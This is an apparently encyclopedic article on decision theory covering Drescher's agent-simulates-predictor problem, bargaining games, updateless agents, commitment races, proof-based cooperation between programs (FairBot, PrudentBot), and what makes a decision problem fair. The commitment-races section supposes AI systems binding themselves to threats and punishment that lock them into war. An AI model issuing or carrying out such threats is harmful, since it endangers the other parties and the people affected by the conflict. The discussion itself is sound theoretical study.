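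Nobody loses when the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, but in this game the players want different things. Eleven pairs of numbers add up to exactly 10, and each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own number. The human would prefer 9 for themselves and 1 for the agent, the agent would prefer the reverse, and the rules favour neither.

### The prisoner's dilemma version

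*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* lowers the limit from 10 to 3. Suppose each player writes either 1 (cooperate) or 2 (defect). The payoffs in dollars are as follows, with the human's first.

| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Human cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Human defects | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The human expects the agent to foresee her move and respond to it. If she cooperates, it will defect and she will get $1. If she defects, it will cooperate and she will get $2. She therefore defects, and the agent cooperates and gets $1.

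This works even if the agent is an imperfect predictor. If it foresees her move with probability p, and otherwise responds to the wrong one, defecting is worth 2p to her. Cooperating is worth 1 whatever p is, so she defects whenever p is above one half.

Readers pointed out that this is not a true prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is better whatever the other player does. Here, a player who is sure that the other will defect does better to cooperate. This makes the game closer to Chicken, where a driver who is sure that the other will keep going does better to swerve.

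In a true prisoner's dilemma, the stronger player's ability to simulate the weaker one can hurt them both. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that has simulated its opponent defects whichever move it predicts, since 3 is more than 2 and 1 is more than 0. An opponent who foresees this would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so she defects too, and each player gets 1 instead of 2.

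### Moving first without a commitment

The result of the number game would be the same if the human wrote down her 9, showed it to the agent and left the room. Once one player has computed the other's choice, the other has in effect already moved, no matter who actually writes first.

One reader compared this with the economist Thomas Schelling's work on commitment. A player can often gain by visibly giving up some of her options, because the other player may be counting on them. If the human might still write 5, the agent has some reason to write 5 as well. Another reader objected that the human has not bound herself to anything. The reply was that the effect on the game is the same, since the agent no longer thinks she could write any number but 9. In Chicken, a driver has to throw the steering wheel out of the window to achieve this, but the human in the number game doesn't need to do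 anything similar because her opponent can predict her choice.

By this logic, a rock on the accelerator can beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. A critic of the example replied that a rock has nothing to lose and so can't win anything either. But a driver who panics or reacts too slowly does have something to lose, and a clever opponent still has to swerve.

Economists had already proved a result of this kind for repeated games. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) studied a repeated two-player game in which one player can use any strategy and the other can use only a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. The automaton's current state determines its move, and its next state depends on the current state and the opponent's move.

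The theorem assumes that the automaton is connected, meaning that the opponent can steer it from any state to any other. The unrestricted player then has a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any other strategy against every connected automaton. In some games the weaker player can exploit this to "blackmail" the stronger one. If the number game were repeated, for example, the weaker player could choose a single-state automaton that always writes 9, and the stronger player would do best to write 1 in every round.

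Without connectedness, an early experiment could do permanent damage. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an automaton playing grim trigger cooperates until its opponent defects, then defects forever. Another automaton always cooperates. An opponent can tell them apart only by defecting, which is profitable against the one that always cooperates but disastrous against grim trigger, so no strategy is best against both. The theorem excludes grim trigger because that automaton can never return to its cooperating state.

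The weaker player has no such advantage in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet show that the unrestricted player can hold the automaton down to the payoff it could guarantee itself against any opponent, even if the automaton need not be connected. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player whose opponent can foresee a rock will lose to paper. Moving first in effect helps only when the other player's best response is good for the first mover.

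### Is it better to compute less?

If predictable players win such games, a powerful agent might seem to have a reason to compute less. LessWrong contributors argued about this in August 2009 while discussing *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. One worried that timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory, allowed "stupid winners", players who gain an advantage from having little computing power.

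Yudkowsky replied that an agent can always use less computing power than it has, and can always follow the strategy it would have followed with less knowledge. He concluded that an agent that regrets having more computing power or knowledge must have a faulty decision theory. He also denied that players would compete to compute less. In his view, who moves first depends on the logical structure of the situation, meaning whose choice responds to whose. In simple cases, players need very little computation to work this out, because the chain of players modeling each other's models soon ends. A player that couldn't do this much could not use the theory at all.

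The other contributor objected that choosing to compute less is different from being unable to compute more. If similar players reason alike, when one decides to compute less, the other may decide the same. A weaker opponent also can't check what a stronger player has done with its spare computing power. A player who lacks that power, and whose opponent knows this, doesn't have this problem.

Yudkowsky also argued that an agent should ignore most threats, since giving in encourages others to make them, but should respond to offers that it wants others to make. The agent that answers a 9 with a 10 follows this advice. He had not worked out what happens when both players want to move first, though he took their symmetry as a strong sign that neither would succeed. His reply sets a standard for a good theory that the UDT agent in the number game does not meet, and it provides no algorithm that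 does.

### Two updateless agents

A policy-selecting agent chooses before it has computed what the other party will do. In 2019 Demski considered what happens when two agents both try this. An updateless agent has an advantage over an opponent that responds to what it learns. In Chicken, the updateless agent can commit to driving straight, and the opponent swerves. An updateless agent wants the option of moving first in every game, because deciding early can do no harm if one of the choices is to decide later.

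Two such agents cannot both move first. Each tries to settle its policy before it learns anything about the other, while hoping that the other will take that policy into account. Demski concluded that they would race to decide on as little information as possible. A whole policy is harder to choose than a single action, but in this race each agent has to choose it sooner and by simpler reasoning, so that the other can predict it.

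The number game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each agent's early beliefs give probability q to the other player working out the agent's number and giving the best answer to it, and the remaining probability to the other player writing 5 regardless. Writing 5 then pays $5 in either case, while writing 9 pays $9 × q on average. If q is more than 5/9, or about 56%, both agents write 9 and get nothing. Two ADT agents crash in Chicken for much the same reason.

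Agents that update also have to guess what their opponents will do, but they can draw on experience with similar players. Game theorists often explain how players reach an equilibrium by supposing that they play repeatedly, in reality or in their imaginations. Demski suspected that some such learning is unavoidable, which is awkward for a theory in which an agent should choose before it learns. Repetition also allows players to sustain cooperation, but according to a result called the folk theorem, it allows many other outcomes too, including some that are very bad for everyone.

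An updateless agent coordinates well with its own copies because they all reason from the same prior. Two agents with different origins have no reason to share a prior, and neither can check the other's without giving up the ignorance it is trying to preserve. Demski did not think that policy selection or UDT 2 solved this problem. He still favoured being updateless about empirical facts. He also suggested that agents might learn from experience when to be updateless, but was unsure whether this would help them coordinate.

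One reader replied that multiplayer games have no best player, because the best strategy depends on who else is playing. This is true of the number game, where the best answer to a 9 is 1 and the best answer to a 1 is 9. Demski agreed, but he wanted a theory that would at least specify how an agent should choose given its uncertainty about the others.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, described a wider version of the difficulty. It affects any agent that judges actions only by their expected consequences and ignores how the situation came about. Such an agent makes threats when it expects the victim to give in, and gives in to credible threats unless it has a reputation to protect. It therefore gains by committing before others do, and becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Which commitment comes first depends on what each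 agent has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time.

The danger is that agents will commit without knowing about each other. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each resolve, after a little thought about game theory, to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into a war.

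Both rules sound fair, but they can give different splits. Suppose two parties divide $10 and the second has no use for more than $5. The product of their gains is highest when each gets $5. But the first party could gain at most $10 and the second at most $5, so if each gets the same fraction of its maximum, the first gets $6.67 and the second $3.33. If each party insists on the rule that gives it more, their demands add up to $11.67.

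Kokotajlo argues that even agents intelligent enough to foresee this problem may commit unwisely, because the race gives them a reason to commit before they have thought enough. They would all benefit if everyone waited, but each does better by committing a little sooner. Programs might also carry out costly threats even though people seldom do, because a program can bind itself far more firmly than a person can by changing its code. People, too, fight ruinous conflicts when no authority restrains them. Kokotajlo was not certain that the problem was serious, but thought that the stakes justified much more work on it.

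Later proposals have not clearly solved the problem of commitment races. One would impose a delay before any commitment becomes binding, after which each party confirms or withdraws its commitment based on what the others have decided. Its designer recognised that the delay would create new races. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent can resist pressure from others by not simulating them until it has committed itself. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, leaving only the claim that the proposal can prevent disaster when both sides commit to demands that overlap only slightly.

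### Cooperation by proof

Some programs avoid the race by making their choices depend on each other's. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's source code before they play. If each tried to simulate the other, neither would ever finish. Programs could instead be written to cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, but then a trivial difference in their code would make both defect.

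Their program FairBot searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. Since PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Slepnev was the first to show that two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect each to wait for the other and both to defect. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.

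1. PA proves that if A is provable, then B is true, because that is how the second FairBot works. Likewise, it proves that if B is provable, then A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part. PA therefore proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate.

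A single argument establishes both programs' choices, so neither moves first. The result also depends on FairBot cooperating once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate. It could get 3 instead of 2 by defecting at that point, much as the agent in Drescher's problem could take an extra $1,000 from a full box. But if a program defected after finding such a proof, step 1 would be false and the proof of cooperation would not exist.

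FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, though it could safely exploit such a program. A program called PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against a program that always defects.

| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Always defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |
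| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot needs the stronger axioms because FairBot defects only when its search fails, and proving that a search of PA will fail requires assuming that PA is consistent. The two players do not have to use the same axioms. It is enough that some shared theory supports the argument from Löb's theorem, that both players' theories can prove everything in the shared theory, and that the shared theory can prove that they do.

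These programs search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a similar result for a FairBot that considers only proofs of fewer than k characters. Two such programs cooperate with each other if k is large enough. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them, like Critch, at first expected both searches to end without finding a proof and both programs to defect.

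The proof needs a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose the theory proves, for every k, that

`if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true`

Then there is some number K such that the theory proves p(k) for every k greater than K. For two FairBots with the same limit, p(k) is the statement that they cooperate.

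Critch's theorem covers many programs besides FairBot, but both players must be able to read each other's source code. Each must cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and must search further when the other's code is longer. Both players' search limits must be large enough for the proof to fit. The limits may otherwise differ, so a player with far more computing power neither gains nor loses by it. The theorem does not apply if one player instead takes the best response to whatever it has computed.

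The players must also agree on what they are trying to achieve. Mutual cooperation is the obvious aim in the prisoner's dilemma, but programs in the number game can aim for different outcomes. Suppose one program writes 5 if it can prove that the other will write at most 5, the other writes 6 if it can prove that the first will write at most 4, and each writes 10 if it finds no proof. Neither will find a proof, so both will write 10 and get nothing.

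Access to source code is also a strong assumption, especially for agents that never interact. In a 2026 discussion of whether such agents could trade, one critic argued that each would have to infer the other's behaviour from a general model of the world, with far too many possible partners to consider. Copies of the same program are an easier case, since each already has a good model of the other. Another participant said that updateless reasoning helps agents use existing coordination but does not help strangers establish it. The suggestion was that strangers might first agree to follow a shared program, chosen before either knew exactly what it would tell them to do.

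## Whether the problem is a fair test of an agent

Predictors and rival players often respond to how an agent reasons as well as to what it does, so losing to them may not count against a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares conceded in 2017 that no agent can do well in every environment, because someone can always design one that punishes a particular kind of agent. Their example is an environment that punishes every agent except those that choose alphabetically. Such an agent picks "one-box" over "two-box" because "o" comes before "t". An agent that one-boxes after comparing the payoffs is punished, even though it makes the same choice.

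### Paying for choices and paying for methods

A decision problem is fair if it pays for what an agent does and not for how it computes. If A and B are programs that each make one choice, and U(A) is what the world pays when A is the agent, fairness requires that

`if A() = B(), then U(A) = U(B)`

Some people consider even the ordinary Newcomb problem unfair because the predictor examines the agent's algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the prediction depends only on the decision the algorithm reaches, so all programs that one-box receive the same amount. In Slepnev's decision-determined problems, too, the payoff depends only on the agent's decision.

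Drescher's problem can violate it. Consider one program that immediately returns "one-box", and another that first runs a calculation far too long for the predictor to follow, then two-boxes if the result ends in 7 and one-boxes otherwise. The result ends in 4, so both programs one-box. Suppose, as in LaVictoire's versions, that a predictor that reaches no verdict leaves the opaque box empty.

| Program | Its choice | Paid by a predictor that can run it to the end | Paid by a weaker predictor |
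|---|---|---|---|
| Returns "one-box" at once | One-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Runs the long calculation first | One-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |

More computing time would not always help the predictor. Suppose it fills the box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. Suppose also that the agent has a halting oracle and one-boxes if and only if PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so the agent one-boxes. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the predictor never finds the proof it needs, however long it searches.

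The UDT agent in Drescher's story does not lose the million in this way. The predictor correctly foresees that the agent will two-box, and the agent gets the same $1,000 as any other two-boxer. The unfairness affects the agent's alternatives. If it one-boxed for reasons the predictor could not follow, it would get nothing, so to get the million it has to change how it reasons as well as what it does.

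In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, Leong (2019) asked whether Yudkowsky and Soares's defence of Newcomb's problem extends to this one. He accepted the defence for Newcomb's problem, but noted that here the predictor may be wrong about any agent whose algorithm is too complex. He agreed that the problem deserves study, but asked whether it belongs to a class of problems in which an agent should be able to get the best result every time.

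Slepnev agreed that the problem does not seem fair in spirit. He had defined three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, using single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. Drescher's problem fits none of them. The three classes also exclude ordinary programs without an oracle, and Slepnev left open whether someone could find a better class. Another respondent thought problems were unfair when they involved physically impossible predictors, such as one that never makes a mistake. That objection hardly applies to Drescher's predictor, which needs only a short argument about a known decision theory.

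### An advantage that the agent cannot share

When Slepnev first posted the problem, one reader objected that the predictor has an unfair advantage in what it knows. In Slepnev's version, the predictor relies on an axiom that the agent's theory is consistent. The agent loses to this predictor, and it cannot have a matching axiom about the predictor's theory without making both theories inconsistent.

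Slepnev replied that arguing about assumptions is usually unproductive, and that progress comes from working out what they imply. He said it had taken him a long time to understand Newcomb's problem because he kept denying its premises. He also noted that number theory looked hopelessly abstract until it was used in cryptography. His reply gives a good reason to study the agent-simulates-predictor problem, but it does not show that the problem is a fair test.

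The formal results address the objection more directly. Even if the predictor lacks the extra axiom and leaves the box empty because it finds no proof, the agent still two-boxes and gets $1,000. The asymmetry is real, but removing it would not get the agent the $1 million.

### Rewarding irrational agents

Causal decision theorists can accept everything in Drescher's story and deny that the agent has made a mistake. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* defends this view for a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The chooser can see whether the million is there, and two-boxing adds $1,000 either way. Schwarz considers two-boxing rational even though most two-boxers leave with $1,000 and almost all one-boxers leave with a million. An agent that has computed the prediction also knows what both boxes contain, so the same reasoning implies that two-boxing is rational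 for it too and that the predictor rewards irrationality.

Schwarz also questions the claim that one-boxers do better. Among agents who find the same amount in the box, two-boxers always get $1,000 more. One-boxers do better only if the comparison also counts how often each kind of agent finds a full box. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent with high lifetime earnings to count this. But the best design depends on the environment, and it would be unwise to build an agent that follows functional decision theory if someone were set on punishing such agents.

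The engineer could also change what the agent wants. A person who would rather be exposed than give in to a blackmailer is a poor target for blackmail, and needs no new decision theory to refuse. The same method would work in Drescher's problem. Suppose a causal agent disliked taking the second box as much as it would dislike losing $1,500. It would one-box whether its simulation showed a full box or an empty one. The predictor could work this out by considering the two cases, so the agent would get the million. If the transparent box held $2,000, the dislike would be too weak and the agent would two-box. Schwarz would not bother with this change, because he thinks Newcomb's problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

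This defence works for someone who also two-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where a causal agent gets only $1,000. It helps supporters of UDT much less, since they recommend their theory partly because agents that follow it get the million. They would have to explain why earnings matter in one problem and not in the other. A UDT agent also one-boxes when a trustworthy messenger tells it that the box is full, so it is willing to give up a guaranteed $1,000. It would be odd to call the same sacrifice irrational only because the agent learned the contents by calculation.

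### How the predictor gets its accuracy

Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) also defends causal decision theory, but concludes that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. As in his earlier work, he holds that an almost perfect predictor of people would have to simulate their thoughts, which gives a causal reasoner grounds to one-box. A less accurate predictor could sort people into categories and base its predictions on how people in each category chose in the past. Neal argues that people should take both boxes when facing that kind of predictor.

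In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. To be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, the predictor always predicts one-boxing for the smaller group and predicts it at random 13.9% of the time for the larger one. Its predictions are then correct for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

With the usual payoffs, someone who knows only the 77% figure has an evidential reason to one-box, since the expected payoff is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing. But someone who knows they are in the larger group and how the predictor treats it assigns a 13.9% probability to the box being full, whatever they choose. The expected payoff is then $139,000 for one-boxing and $140,000 for two-boxing, so evidential and causal reasoning both favor two-boxing.

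This kind of predictor is unfair by the definition above, because a one-boxer from the smaller group always gets the million, while a one-boxer from the larger group gets it 13.9% of the time. A predictor that faithfully simulates each person pays both of them according to their choices. Whether the problem is a fair test can therefore depend on how the predictor works, even when the boxes and payoffs are the same.

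Neal counts such a case as a Newcomb problem only if nothing the chooser knows would change the probability that the prediction is correct, given the choice. He applies this to a game-show story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that almost all such students take both boxes, so before choosing she can infer that the opaque box is empty. Her situation is then essentially the version with transparent boxes. Neal notes that supporters of both causal and evidential decision theory widely favour two-boxing in that version, though Yudkowsky and Soares do not.

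The agent in Drescher's problem also fails this requirement, because it has worked out the prediction. The predictor resembles the oracle in the story, since it identifies the agent's decision theory and infers what agents of that kind do. It can be far more accurate than Neal's category predictor because every agent in the category makes the same choice for the same reason. Neal claims that near-perfect prediction needs simulation only when the choosers are human, and he excludes groups in which everyone chooses alike because predicting them would be trivial. By his standards, Drescher's problem is not a Newcomb problem, and two-boxing in it is unsurprising. A designer must still decide which agent to build for it.

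### Strategies and the procedures that pick them

Another objection is that the problem is badly posed. A reader of Slepnev's post argued that the problem confuses an agent's strategy with the decision theory that picks the strategy, and proposed keeping the two separate.

```
World:            strategy -> outcome
Strategy:         observation -> decision
Decision theory:  world and preferences -> strategy
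```

The agent's strategy is the only input to the world, which includes the predictor, so the predictor may examine the strategy but not the decision theory that produced it. Drescher's predictor breaks this rule because it reasons from the fact that the agent runs UDT.

The difficulty would disappear if everyone followed the rule. The world returns $1,000,000 for the strategy "always one-box" and $1,000 for "always two-box", so a decision theory that compares strategies picks one-boxing. It never has to treat one prediction as settled, because the prediction can differ for each strategy.

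The scheme works by placing the decision theory outside the world, but a real agent has to run its decision theory inside the world. The same computer picks the strategy and carries it out, and anyone who can read the code for one can probably read the code for the other. People also predict each other from how they make up their minds, so a rule against doing so would exclude many ordinary cases. Policy selection can be seen as an attempt to separate these two steps within a single program, with an early stage that picks the strategy and a later stage that follows it. The unsolved problem of when to choose is then the problem of where to divide the stages.

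### Predictability as a choice

If an agent's procedure is part of what it does, the problem may be fair in a wider sense. An agent can choose to stop thinking early, or to reason in a way that a weaker observer can follow. The program that runs the long calculation gets nothing, but it did not have to run it.

Jessica Taylor gave Leong a related answer. She imagined a long series of rounds in which both parties know everything that happened earlier, and the predictor is a logical inductor. The predictor eventually learns whatever policy the agent follows, regardless of the agent's source code. The two programs in the table would then receive the same payoff, because the predictor would learn that each always one-boxes. The argument covers only the long run. The source code can still affect how many rounds the predictor needs, and a program that is hard to understand may lose a million dollars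 in each of those rounds.

Dai suggested a different standard, that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. He thought Drescher had distilled this problem from the number game, which resembles real bargaining. (Soares and Fallenstein credit that game to Slepnev, but Dai believes he devised it himself.) Leong objected that real situations can be unfair too, as in games where being too rational gives the other players a reason to remove you.

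Dai then asked why anyone would define fairness to exclude a problem that looked solvable. Leong suspected that an agent could do well on problems like this only by doing badly on others. Dai replied that if one theory suits these problems and another suits the rest, a third could have the agent identify the problem it faces and use whichever of the two is better. He thought it more useful to look for the best trade-off across the problems that agents will actually face. Leong still saw value in defining classes of fair problems, because earlier attempts had led to causal and timeless decision theory.

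Dai's switching agent has to identify the problem without becoming unpredictable. Suppose the predictor can follow a million steps of reasoning, and the agent needs ten million to discover that the predictor is weak. By the time the agent learns that simple reasoning works better, it has already done too much reasoning for the predictor to follow. It can still succeed if there is a short argument about how its search will end, but there may not be one. An agent that identifies problems by simulating everything in them would also learn the prediction, and would then have to ignore it.

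### Which problems remain unfair

Even if running time and transparency count as choices, the alphabetical case shows that not every feature of an agent does, so some problems can still be unfair. Suppose a predictor pays any agent that finally chooses alphabetically, whatever its reasons. An agent could work out that it would be paid for choosing alphabetically, hand control to an alphabetical routine, and collect the money. But if the predictor pays only agents that have never compared payoffs, an agent that compares them to decide whether to choose alphabetically is already ineligible.

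Drescher's predictor is more lenient. It fills the box for an agent that one-boxes because one-boxing pays, as long as it can follow the agent's reasoning. By contrast, the LessWrong post *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a plainly unfair problem called Discrimination, in which the predictor leaves the opaque box empty whenever it detects an agent running timeless decision theory. Such an agent cannot improve its payoff by thinking less or reasoning more simply. So even in the wider sense, a problem is unfair if it pays agents according to what they are and nothing they decide can change that.

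Even when such problems are excluded, no agent does best on all the rest. The main examples in *Problematic Problems for TDT* are fair even in the strict sense. In one, the predictor simulates a timeless agent facing the same problem and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent one-boxes, so every visitor finds the same contents. A timeless agent knows that its choice matches the simulated one, so it one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, while a causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

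The timeless agent does slightly worse than the causal agent even if a coin toss decides which of them the predictor simulates. The causal agent two-boxes when simulated, so the box is empty half the time. The timeless agent averages $500,000 and the causal agent $501,000. Two-boxing would not help the timeless agent, because the box would then always be empty and both would get $1,000.

Schwarz gives an example without a predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If he follows it too, he has to suppose that his father would have made the same decision he does, so if he decides against children, he might never have existed. He values existing, so he has children. A causal agent with the same father has no children and is happier.

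The same approach can defeat any decision theory. Suppose the world computes what an agent with that theory would do in this problem, then pays 5 for that action and 10 for any other. The problem is fair because agents that act alike receive the same amount. An agent that follows the theory always gets 5, while a program that takes a different action gets 10. Researchers have proved a version of this for agents written in provability logic, including modal UDT. Choosing at random does not avoid the difficulty. If there are ten boxes and the world puts the prize in the one the agent is least likely to pick, the agent wins at most 10% of the time.

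One reader of that proof thought these failures were not much of a defect. The winning agent has to think longer than the losing one, so it wins by knowing something extra. If the loser were told what the winner would do, it could do just as well. A related theorem supports this for modal UDT. If provability logic shows that a problem is fair, adding some finite set of true axioms lets modal UDT do as well as any agent could. But the agent with the added axioms is a new agent, and someone could design another problem to defeat it.

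Extra true axioms would not help modal UDT in Drescher's problem, since it would still two-box after tracing the predictor's run. The agent already has all the facts about the boxes and would do better with a decision rule that did not act on them, whereas in the fair problems it loses because it lacks a fact.
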